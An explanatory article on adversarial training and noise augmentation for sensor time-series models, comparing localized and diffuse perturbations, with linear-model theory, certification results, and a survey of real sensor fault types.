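# Localized or Diffuse Perturbations in Adversarial Training of Sequence Models

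## The choice between training perturbations

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models robust to damaged or manipulated inputs. During training, a search procedure alters each input to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model learns from the altered version. Researchers developed the method largely on images, where an attacker changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers who apply it to sensor data often worry instead about a sensor that sticks or a connection that drops out for a minute. They have to decide whether to train on small changes across the whole input or large changes in a small part of it, and whether to choose those changes by search or at random.

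### Windows and perturbation models

A sequence model takes ordered input. For sensor data, this is usually a window of consecutive time steps, arranged as a grid of time steps by channels, with one channel per sensor or variable. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors. In its heart-rate task, a window holds 512 time steps from 6 channels of a wrist-worn device, and the model returns the heart rate in beats per minute. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses windows that cover 96 hours and, in a dataset of freeway sensors, 862 channels. A speech recognizer takes a recording, often one long channel of sound amplitudes. A language model takes text split into words or pieces of words. Because numerical noise can't be added directly to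 a word, perturbing text means swapping, deleting or misspelling words, or adding noise to the vectors that represent them inside the model.

The model receives x + δ, where x is the clean window and δ is the change, or perturbation. A perturbation model is the set or distribution of perturbations that a model is trained or tested against. For example, all spikes of height up to 3 on one time step form a set, while independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every step is a distribution. An engineer can average over samples from a distribution or search a set for its worst member.

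### Averaging and searching

Noise augmentation, which means training on inputs with added random noise, minimizes an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, y the correct answer, P the noise distribution and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. In practice, the training program draws new noise each time it uses a window, then takes an ordinary training step.

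Adversarial training puts a maximum where the average over noise stood. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that much later work builds on:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization attacks the current model by searching S for the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. If the maximum loss is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in S, which a small average loss does not guarantee. This guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside S.

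Worst-case perturbations can change a model's output far more than random noise of similar size. Suppose a model adds up 100 readings. If each reading gets independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise largely cancels and the sum typically moves by about 1. A search that can shift each reading by 0.1 in either direction will shift them all the same way, moving the sum by 10. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyzed this gap for nonlinear classifiers, which are fairly robust to random noise but vulnerable to worst-case changes. They also derived bounds for a "semi-random" regime in between. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) applies a similar compromise to training. Its method allows failure on a small share of the perturbations in S, on the argument that a few rare ones cause most of the accuracy loss from adversarial training.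 Random and worst-case perturbations are therefore two ends of a scale, though most experiments use one or the other.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in S and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction, returns to the nearest point of S if the step has left the set, and repeats. In the common version, every input value moves by the same small amount per step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They treated PGD as a fair approximation of the true maximum mainly because of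 this result, which concerns small changes spread over all pixels.

Randomized smoothing, by contrast, adds noise when the model is in use. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and return the most common class. The method also yields a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, against perturbations up to a computed size. For numerical outputs, the smoothed prediction is the average over the noisy copies (*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, 2022). The underlying model has to work on noisy inputs, so practitioners usually train it on the same noise, as *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) does. A result for "smoothing" is therefore often a result for smoothing plus noise augmentation. In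 the experiments of *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), which separated the two, adding noise in training as well helped one prediction model under both ways of applying the noise and another under only one of them.

### Two decisions

Choosing a training perturbation means deciding where the damage falls and how to pick it. These decisions are independent and together give four recipes.

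| | Diffuse: every time step and channel | Localized: a few time steps or channels |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Noise augmentation | Random masking, channel dropout |
| **Worst-case** | Global adversarial training | Sparse adversarial training |

Random masking blanks out randomly chosen parts of the window. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) describes one version that sets individual points to zero with probability one half and another that zeroes short segments. Channel dropout zeroes whole sensors or variables. These perturbations can be only loosely localized. The channel dropout that Brandt and colleagues test keeps a random non-empty subset of channels. With six channels, it keeps about three on average, so it removes roughly half the window.

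Global adversarial training uses standard PGD, which can change every time step and channel by a small amount. Sparse adversarial training changes only a few positions, often by a lot. Finding a sparse perturbation is harder because the search must choose the positions as well as the values. Working with images, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*) found that a one-step search picks poor positions, and that a model trained on it can end up resisting that weak attack but not stronger ones. For time series, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026, *ARTA*) train a second neural network alongside an anomaly detector to find the few time steps where a change disturbs the detector most.

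Hojjati and Armanfard contrast their method with "diffuse, unstructured noise", which they leave out of training because they consider it well handled already. Noise augmentation and sparse adversarial training sit at opposite corners of the table, so going from one to the other changes both where the damage falls and how it is chosen. If the sparsely trained model then holds up better, the cause may be the concentration, the search, or the combination. Separating them takes the other two recipes. Random masking of equally many time steps keeps the damage concentrated but drops the search, while global adversarial training keeps the search but spreads the damage out. Hojjati and Armanfard also describe conventional adversarial training as injecting diffuse noise. The perturbations that PGD produces are diffuse, but they are not noise in the sense of the top row, because the search fits every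 value to the weaknesses of the model being trained.

### Localized in time, localized in a channel

A perturbation can be localized in time or in a channel. The first kind occupies one or a few short stretches of the window, like a spike or a burst of missing values. The second stays within a single sensor or variable but may last for the whole window, as when a thermometer reads two degrees high all day.

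The simulated faults of Windmann and colleagues differ in how localized they are in time and across channels. Their spike changes one time step in each affected channel, while their missing-data fault leaves a gap of up to half the window in all channels at once. Drift and Gaussian noise last for the full window but affect at most half of the eligible channels, so even the noise is partly localized. Brandt and colleagues always perturb one channel at a time. In their heart-rate task, a stuck sensor alters 512 of the 3,072 values in the window, which is every time step of one channel.

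Attackers have limited perturbations to certain time steps and to certain series. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the most critical time steps, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes one from 2023 that changes only a subset of related series. In training, *ARTA* uses a mask with one value per time step, shared by all sensors. A detector trained on such masks is exposed to time steps where every sensor is disturbed together, but never to a single sensor that stays wrong throughout the sequence.

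### How large is the damage?

Even when location and selection are settled, two recipes can differ simply because one does more damage. Comparing the sizes of perturbations requires a measure, and the common measures disagree. In a window of 100 time steps and one channel, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every step has an expected sum of squares, often called the energy, of 100 × 0.01 = 1. A spike of height 1 on a single step, with the other 99 unchanged, also has an energy of 1. The table shows that the two differ widely by other measures, and includes two more perturbations of the same energy.

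| Perturbation of a 100-step window | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 100 | about 8 | about 1 | about 0.27 |
| Shift of exactly 0.1 at every step | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Burst of 0.32 on ten steps | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| One spike of height 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L0 counts the values that changed. L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. L2 is the square root of the perturbation's energy, which is its ordinary length as a vector. L-infinity is the largest absolute change at any position. Unlike the other three, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its count the same.

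Limiting one of these measures defines a set S and largely determines where the damage may fall. A limit of 0.1 on L-infinity allows a shift at every step but forbids the spike, which is why global adversarial training normally uses it. A limit of 1 on L0 allows the spike, at any height within the range of the data, but forbids the other perturbations in the table. A limit of 1 on L2 allows the shift, the burst and the spike. A limit of 1 on L1 allows only the spike from the table, but it does not guarantee sparse damage. A shift of 0.01 at all 100 steps also has an L1 size of 1, and Zhong and colleagues point to attacks under L1 limits that are not sparse at all. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) measures how concentrated a perturbation is, regardless of its size, with a score based on the ratio of L1 to L2. The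 score is 1 for the single spike, 0 for the even shift and about 0.2 for the Gaussian noise.

Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 length of 1 is enough to change one pixel of a photograph by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. One possible rule for a fair comparison is to give localized and diffuse perturbations equal energy, meaning equal L2 length. The usual limits don't follow this rule. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Zhong and colleagues list them as 360 for L0, 24 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Changing all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual L2 limit. Duhme and colleagues, who remark that researchers often set attack sizes arbitrarily, match attacks by harm instead, raising the limit for each norm until the model's accuracy falls to a third of its normal value. Matching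 by harm makes localized perturbations larger at each point they change. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), an attack on 40% of the time steps had nearly the same effect as an attack on all of them, but it made larger changes at each step it altered.

Han's study of time-series classifiers usefully compares noise, masking and PGD training, but it does not match their perturbation sizes, which differ widely. On a 100-step series with mean zero and variance one, the Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.3) has an L2 norm of about 3, and zeroing half the points gives about 7. The attacks change each value by at most 0.1, so their L2 norm is at most 1. Adversarial training used 40 PGD iterations, and if these took the step of 0.0005 that Han reports for the attacks, no value could move by much more than 0.02.

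Training and test perturbations can be mismatched in the same way. Brandt and colleagues chose their PGD limits from 0.05 to 0.3 standard deviations per value, while their test faults reach 3 standard deviations. The strongest faults are at least ten times larger than any training perturbation in L-infinity norm. In L2 norm, whether they are larger depends on the fault. A perturbation of 0.3 in every value of the heart-rate window has an L2 norm of about 17, compared with about 68 for a constant offset of 3 in one channel and 3 for a single spike of 3.

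### The question

Suppose an engineer has a sequence model that will run for years on inputs that sometimes go wrong, more often through wear and accident than malice. The engineer can train it on a few large, concentrated disturbances chosen to increase its error most, on faint disturbances of the whole input chosen the same way, or on random noise, with or without smoothing afterwards. The engineer needs to know which option gives the smallest errors when a real sensor fails in a way the training set didn't include, and how much accuracy the model loses on undamaged data. If concentrated worst-case disturbances work best, the engineer will also want to know whether the compute-heavy search for them was necessary, or whether blanking out random stretches and sensors would have worked as well.

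## Theory: what each perturbation makes a model ignore

A linear model multiplies every reading in the window by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A short calculation shows what each training recipe does to such a model. Few sequence models in use are this simple, but part of the result carries over to neural networks.

### Penalties on the weights

Call the weights w, the clean window x and the clean error r = y − w·x, where w·x is the model's output. A perturbation δ moves the output by w·δ, so the squared error becomes (r − w·δ)². For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at every step, the expected squared error is

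$$\mathbb{E}\,(r - w\cdot\delta)^2 = r^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t w_t^2$$

The cross term between r and the noise averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. Noise augmentation is therefore equivalent to ridge regression, which is ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training a neural network with a small amount of noise similarly adds a penalty, approximately on the slope of the output with respect to the input.

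For adversarial training, suppose that the allowed set S contains −δ whenever it contains δ. The search can then always pick the sign that makes the error worse:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\,(r - w\cdot\delta)^2 = \Big(|r| + \max_{\delta\in S}\, w\cdot\delta\Big)^2$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies this formula for sets defined by a limit on a norm. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the most damaging perturbation shifts every reading by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by ε times the sum of absolute weights. Under an L2 limit of ε, the most damaging perturbation points in the direction of w and moves the output by ε times the Euclidean length of w.

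The same reasoning applies to sparse damage. If the search can change any k steps, each by at most a, it changes the k steps with the largest absolute weights. If the k steps must be adjacent, as in a burst, it changes the run of k steps with the largest sum of absolute weights.

The table applies these results to two models with a window of 100 steps and one channel. The first returns the last reading, and the second returns the average of all 100. Both models' weights sum to 1, so both are correct when the quantity is steady and the readings are clean.

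| Perturbation | Size of the effect on the output | Last step only | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ | σ × Euclidean length of w (a standard deviation) | σ | σ/10 |
| Worst change, L-infinity limit ε | ε × sum of absolute weights | ε | ε |
| Worst change, L2 limit ε | ε × Euclidean length of w | ε | ε/10 |
| Worst single spike of height a | a × largest absolute weight | a | a/100 |
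| Worst ten spikes of height a | a × sum of the ten largest absolute weights | a | a/10 |
| Worst ten-step burst of height a | a × heaviest run of ten absolute weights | a | a/10 |
| Constant offset a | a × absolute value of the sum of weights | a | a |

Searched perturbations also raise the training loss more than random ones of the same size per step, because the worst-case perturbation increases the size of the error before squaring. If the last-step model has a clean error of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises its expected squared error from 1 to 1.01, while a search with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 raises it to 1.21.

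### Spreading reliance over time

Noise training and sparse adversarial training both favor the averaging model. Compared with the last-step model, it is affected a tenth as much by noise and a hundredth as much by the worst spike. L-infinity training favors neither model, since the absolute weights sum to 1 in both. On real data, where some readings predict slightly better than others, it tends to concentrate the weights on a few readings. Ribeiro and colleagues tested several methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. L-infinity training gave almost the same weights as the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. L-infinity training can therefore leave a linear model relying on a few time steps, which makes it more vulnerable to a spike.

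*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion for an attacker who tries to change few features. It argues that the best defense is then to penalize the largest absolute weight, which tends to make all weights equal in size. It also proposes a penalty that combines the largest absolute weight with the sum of absolute weights, for users who want some weights to be zero.

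In a linear model with squared loss, random spikes have the same expected effect as noise of equal energy. A spike of height 1 and random sign, placed on a random one of the 100 steps, adds 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the expected squared error. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 on every step adds the same amount. The penalty shifts to the largest weight only when a search chooses the most damaging step. Random masking is also close to noise. If a program zeroes each reading with probability one half and doubles the rest to compensate, the expected squared error rises by the sum of the squared products of weight and reading. This is a ridge penalty that is stronger on weights applied to larger readings.

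Bursts are different because they affect neighboring steps together. Suppose one model averages the last ten readings and another averages every tenth reading across the window. Noise, single spikes and ten freely placed spikes have the same effect on both. A ten-step burst of height a changes the first model's output by a and the second's by only a/10, since it can hit only one of the readings the second model uses. Unlike training on noise, training on bursts therefore favors models that use readings far apart in time.

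Spreading weight over many readings makes the estimate lag when the quantity moves. If the quantity rises by 0.01 per step, the average of the last 100 readings lags the current value by about 0.5, while the last-step model has no lag. This lag adds to the clean error, which limits how far any of these penalties can push a model towards averaging.

None of the recipes removes a constant offset, because a sensor that reads one degree too high produces the same window as a true rise of one degree. A model that estimates a level needs weights that sum to about 1, so that its output rises by one degree when the true level does. L-infinity training includes small offsets among its perturbations, but it can reduce their effect only by shrinking the weights, which also makes the model underestimate true changes. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the best weights are all zero once the perturbations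 exceed a size that depends on the data.

There are two ways around this. The first works for targets that depend only on changes in the signal, such as heart rate, which depends on the rhythm of a pulse signal. Weights that sum to zero may be enough for these targets, and they cancel an offset. The second is to use several sensors. If four thermometers measure the same temperature and the model gives each a quarter of the total weight, an offset of a in one of them moves the output by a/4. Channel dropout favors this arrangement. With the same doubling as before, dropping each channel with probability one half adds the sum of the squared channel contributions to the expected squared error. One thermometer that contributes 20 degrees adds 400, while four that contribute 5 degrees each add 100 in total.

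### Large spikes, medians and patches

Averaging protects against spikes only if their height is limited. A faulty reading of 10,000 moves a 100-step average by about 100. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted readings that can move an estimate by an arbitrary amount. One corrupted reading can do this to an average, so the average's breakdown point approaches zero as the window grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because it stays within the range of the clean readings as long as fewer than half of all readings are corrupted. Fixed weights cannot reproduce a median, so no training perturbation can give a linear model this protection.

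Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, compared the median with the average on simulated robots. The robot's controller predicts several steps ahead, so in the main setting seven or eight overlapping predictions cover most moments. The standard method combines them in a weighted average. Jiang corrupted short bursts of camera observations. In 53,704 moments when some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupt, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the average left it in 81% to 93% of cases. In one task, replacing the average with the median raised the success rate from 34% to 68% without retraining. When the camera delivered blank frames, the median raised success from 51% to 69%.

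Jiang also compared the median with adversarial training. The median recovered 75% to 82% of the success lost to the bursts. A controller whose image encoder had trained on a patch placed in the camera image recovered at most 13%, and none of its gains was statistically significant. But the median, like the average, can't correct an offset shared by every prediction, because it shifts by the same amount. When a patch fixed in the scene distorted all overlapping predictions alike, both methods succeeded in 19% of trials.

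*Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) shows that any linear classifier does no better than guessing once an attacker can change a single reading without limit. The paper's remedy, truncation, multiplies each reading by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. The paper proves that if an attacker changes at most k readings, the truncated sum differs from the clean sum by at most 8k times the largest clean product. For the 100-step average with clean readings between −3 and 3, a single spike of any height can therefore cause a difference of at most 0.24.

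*Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) shows how many changed readings any classifier can tolerate in a window of d readings, each containing noise and a faint signal of size proportional to 1/√d. If the number of changed readings grows more slowly than √d, truncation achieves the same error as the best classifier without an attacker, in the limit of long windows. If it grows faster, no classifier does better than guessing. This is because each reading has almost the same distribution under both classes, so an attacker needs to alter only about √d readings to make the distributions match. For 10,000 readings, √d is 100, or 1% of the window. The median's limit of one half is much higher because it only guarantees that the median stays within the range of the clean readings, which here is much wider than the signal.

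These results suggest that sparse adversarial training works best in a model that can discard outliers. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) supports this for the Gaussian setting, where truncation and adversarial training together come close to the best possible error. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) bounds how much the error of adversarially trained truncated classifiers can rise from training data to new data, for any data distribution.

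The arrangement of outliers in time matters as much as their number. In 1972, A. J. Fox distinguished between an error that affects one recorded value and a shock to the underlying process, which carries over into later values. A model should ignore the error and respond to the shock, but the two look the same at the last step of a window. In 1986, R. Douglas Martin and Victor Yohai gave a general model of contaminated time series that covers both isolated outliers and patches of adjacent ones.

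A filter that handles isolated outliers can fail when outliers come in patches. Suppose a model takes the median of every five consecutive readings and 5% of all readings are corrupt. If the corrupt readings fall independently, only about 0.1% of groups contain three or more, enough to corrupt the median. If they arrive in patches of 50, the filter fails on about 5% of groups, more than forty times as often. A network trained on isolated spikes could learn such a short filter and then fail on a minute-long dropout. Its training perturbations should include patches as long as the expected failures.

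### When robustness to one perturbation costs another

L-infinity changes harm the two models in the table equally because all their readings are equally informative. The effects differ if one reading is strong and the others are weak. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyze a task of this kind with two classes, +1 and −1. One reading equals the class with high probability. The others are noisy, with standard deviation 1 and a small mean of the same sign as the class.

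With 100 weak readings of mean 0.2, a classifier that adds them up is right about 98% of the time. An L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong reading from +1 to −1, but it barely affects this classifier, whose sum is typically around 20. An L-infinity change of 0.4 defeats the classifier by turning every mean of 0.2 into −0.2. A classifier that uses only the strong reading withstands any L-infinity change below 1 but fails under the L1 change.

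Tramèr and Boneh prove that, with these two limits, any classifier's two worst-case error rates average at least one half, which is no better than guessing. After its strong reading is reversed, a window of class +1 has weak readings with mean 0.2 and a strong reading that usually equals −1. Adding 0.4 to each weak reading in a window of class −1 produces the same distribution, so no classifier can tell which class the changed windows came from.

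The theorem depends on the sizes of the perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both types but not mixtures of the two. By contrast, a linear classifier that resists each of two norm-limited attacks also resists any weighted combination of them. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on small images, training on several perturbation types usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training on each type alone.

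For sensor data, L-infinity and sparse training are most likely to conflict when there is one precise instrument and many crude ones. L-infinity training then pushes a model to rely on the precise instrument, while sparse training pushes it to rely on the crude ones. An engineer who expects the precise instrument to fail occasionally has a reason to prefer sparse training. L-infinity training is safer if such failures are less likely than small errors shared by all the crude instruments, which a common power supply could cause.

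### From random noise to the worst case

Fawzi and colleagues find that when a classifier's decision boundary, the surface between two classes, is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation, the shortest one that changes the class. Here d is the number of values in the input. The factor is 10 for a window of 100 values and about 55 for the 3,072-value heart-rate window described earlier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for several kinds of noise and confirms the predictions on image classifiers.

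Their semi-random regime confines the search to m randomly chosen directions, which lowers the factor to √(d/m). Localized training can use this by picking a ten-step stretch at random and searching only for the worst values within it. For the 100-step average, the shortest damaging perturbation in that stretch is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the shortest one overall, compared with a factor of about 10 for random noise. This closes most of the gap without any search over positions. It works badly for the last-step model, because most stretches miss the last step, which is the only one that affects the output.

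*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) shows that, for a linear classifier, the error rate at a given noise level determines the L2 distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one. If 1% of noisy copies of an input are misclassified at a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is 0.23. The image classifiers in the paper were mostly close to this linear prediction. Noise augmentation and adversarial training each improved robustness to the other's perturbations, which makes sense if both mainly increase that distance.

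The noise test is a much poorer guide to robustness against spikes, because two models with identical scores under Gaussian noise can differ tenfold in the spike they withstand. Suppose we add a threshold to each of the two models in the table to make it a classifier, chosen so that 1% of copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1 are misclassified. Both models then have an L2 distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. A spike of 0.23 on the last step changes the first model's answer, but it takes a spike of 2.3 to change the second's.

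Ford and colleagues found that both kinds of training made image classifiers less accurate under fog and contrast changes. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55% after adversarial training and 85% after ordinary training. These disturbances affect the whole image at once, somewhat as an offset or a wrong gain affects a whole channel.

### Certificates for noise and for masking

The certificate from randomized smoothing has a simple form when there are two classes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the underlying classifier returns the top class with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed answer cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

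$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this covers a single spike of up to 1.16, a ten-step burst of up to 0.37, or an offset of up to 0.116 over 100 steps. A single three-sigma spike, which has a norm of 3, lies well outside it. To cover that spike at the same p, σ would have to be about 1.3, so that the noise is larger than the signal's own variation. Cohen and colleagues measured what more noise costs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy on undamaged images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

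They also prove that the guarantee is as large as it can be without further knowledge of the classifier, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's answers, because the noise raises the output as often as it lowers it. Averaging a linear model's numerical output over noisy copies of the input likewise gives the original output. If a model is close to linear, any gain in a smoothing experiment must therefore come mostly from the noise used in training. Researchers have also derived smoothing bounds for forecasting models.

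The sparse counterpart replaces noise with masking. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k of the d input values at random, blank out the rest, classify many such copies and take a majority vote. If an attacker changes ρ values, only copies that contain at least one of them can give a different answer. Their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}$$

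and the vote is safe if p − Δ is above one half, where p is now the share of copies that vote for the top class. Take a window of 100 steps, keep ten, and suppose that p = 0.99. The guarantee then covers any six changed steps, of any height. It gives no protection against an offset of even 0.01 on every step, which the Gaussian certificate handles easily.

The guarantee is much stronger if the damage is known to be contiguous. Each copy can then keep ten adjacent steps instead of ten scattered ones. A 100-step window has 91 such blocks, and a burst of 35 steps touches at most 44 of them. If the model classifies 90 of the 91 blocks correctly on clean data, it still classifies at least 46 correctly during the burst, which is a majority. The guarantee now covers 35 steps instead of six, but it requires that ten adjacent readings are usually enough to identify the right class.

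Levine and Feizi faced the same trade-off in choosing k. On images of handwritten digits, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave about 97% accuracy and a guarantee against eight changed pixels for more than half the images. Keeping five pixels gave only about 32% accuracy. They train the underlying classifier on masked images, with no search during training, so their method includes the random-masking recipe. They also encode a missing pixel differently from a black one, which makes sense for sensors too, since zero is often a valid reading.

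Random masking has a provable guarantee against sparse worst-case damage that sparse adversarial training does not automatically have, although Hojjati and Armanfard prove stability results for detectors facing their sparse masks. The masking guarantee holds only if each prediction at inference is also a vote over randomly masked copies of the input. If a model is trained on masked inputs but then run once on the full window, the guarantee no longer applies, though some of the robustness may remain.

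### Beyond fixed weights and norm limits

Sparse adversarial training is difficult partly because the positions are hard to choose and partly because the worst perturbation can jump as the weights change. Suppose steps 40 and 41 have nearly equal weights and the search may add one spike of height 3. A tiny weight update can move the worst spike from one step to the other, a jump of 4.2 in L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, a weight that crosses zero reverses the shift at its own step, a jump of 0.2. Zhong and colleagues prove for classifiers in general that larger jumps allow larger sudden changes in the training gradient. They calculate that the possible jumps are far larger under the usual L0 limit than under the usual limits on other norms.

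These jumps worsen the failure of one-step sparse training described earlier. On small images, a model that Zhong and colleagues trained with one step had 0% accuracy against strong attacks on 20 pixels, compared with 36% after training with a 20-step search. Softer target labels and a loss that balances clean against damaged inputs made training smoother and narrowed the gap. When sparse adversarial training performs badly in an experiment, the cause may therefore be a weak search rather than a poor choice of perturbation.

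Norm limits fit some sequence problems badly. If a one-step pulse of height 3 arrives one step late, the new series differs from the original by 4.2 in L2 norm, although the pulse's shape is unchanged. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, define the set of allowed perturbations by a distance that first aligns the two series in time. This is a more natural model of clock errors and delays than any of the norms. They report that their method produces more robust classifiers than earlier training methods.

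The table extends to the simplest recurrent model, which updates a running value with each new reading. If it keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new reading, its weights going back in time are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Noise moves the output by 0.23σ, the worst spike by 0.1a and the worst ten-step burst by 0.65a. Under noise and single spikes, this model is much closer to the 100-step average than to the last-step model, but a recent burst still shifts the output by most of the burst's size. Slower forgetting would reduce that shift but increase the lag. The same trade-off applies to each running value in a linear state-space model, which combines many of them.

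Attention layers and gated recurrent networks compute their weights from the input, so a perturbation can change the weights as well as the readings. A model could learn to give an implausible reading almost no weight, which would act like truncation. But an adversarial search could also find a spike that receives more weight than the clean reading did. The fixed-weight calculation cannot predict which of these a given training recipe produces. Noise training exposes the model to few large isolated values, and experiments are needed to show whether sparse training teaches such a network to discard them.

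## Field records of sensor and signal failures

Training a network to discard large isolated readings is worthwhile only if real sensors produce such readings often, or if rare ones do serious damage. Engineers have classified sensor faults in detail but have seldom counted them. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, note that few recordings of real sensor faults exist and that particular faults are hard to produce on purpose. Some of the best counts still come from four sensor networks of the early and mid-2000s.

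### Kinds of fault

Balaban and colleagues distinguish five faults: bias (a constant offset), drift (an offset that changes over time), scaling (a wrong gain), noise, and hard faults, in which the signal disappears or sticks at one value. They treat intermittent faults separately, because any of the five can come and go. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) has a similar list that leaves out scaling and adds outliers and trimming, where a sensor reads correctly only within a limited range. *Tureis* (2026), on fault-tolerant smart homes, lists outliers, spikes, stuck values, high noise and drift as the most common faults in sensors that keep reporting.

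The table uses "spike" to mean a single bad reading, as most work does. Ni (2008), in *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods*, instead calls a single bad reading an outlier and reserves "spike" for an abrupt change that lasts at least a few readings. An ammonium sensor in Bangladesh produced two spikes in Ni's sense, one covering four readings in about ten minutes and the other lasting about 40 hours. The durations in the table mostly follow Ni.

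| Fault | Extent in time | Extent across channels | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Localized | One channel | One reading |
| Dropout | Localized or whole window | One channel, one device or a block of devices | From one lost message to permanent |
| Stuck value | Often whole window | One channel, or many if power fails | Hours, or the rest of the deployment |
| Saturation | Localized, in episodes | Every sensor exposed to the same extreme | Until the quantity returns to range |
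| Bias | Whole window | One channel | Until recalibration |
| Drift | Whole window | One channel | Until recalibration |
| Scaling | Whole window | One channel | Until recalibration or repair |
| Excess noise | Often whole window | One channel, or many if batteries weaken together | Usually until repair |

None of these faults is diffuse in the sense of making small, independent changes to every channel. The ordinary measurement noise of healthy sensors does fit that description, but Ni counts noise as a fault only when it exceeds the expected variation. In the noise fault that Balaban and colleagues describe, random values replace the signal entirely.

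Most of the faults are long-lasting because their physical causes persist. A corroded junction biases a thermocouple until someone replaces it, and a resistance thermometer exposed to high temperatures can drift by several degrees a year. Loose contacts and poor radio links cause shorter faults. Jesus and colleagues point out that communication software usually detects and discards corrupted messages, leaving gaps in the data instead of wrong values.

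The gaps in a window must then be filled before a model can use it. According to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), the standard fallback is a statistic from the training data, typically the channel's mean. The model's input from a dead sensor therefore often looks like a reading stuck at a plausible value. Power interruptions can do this to a whole block of sensors at once.

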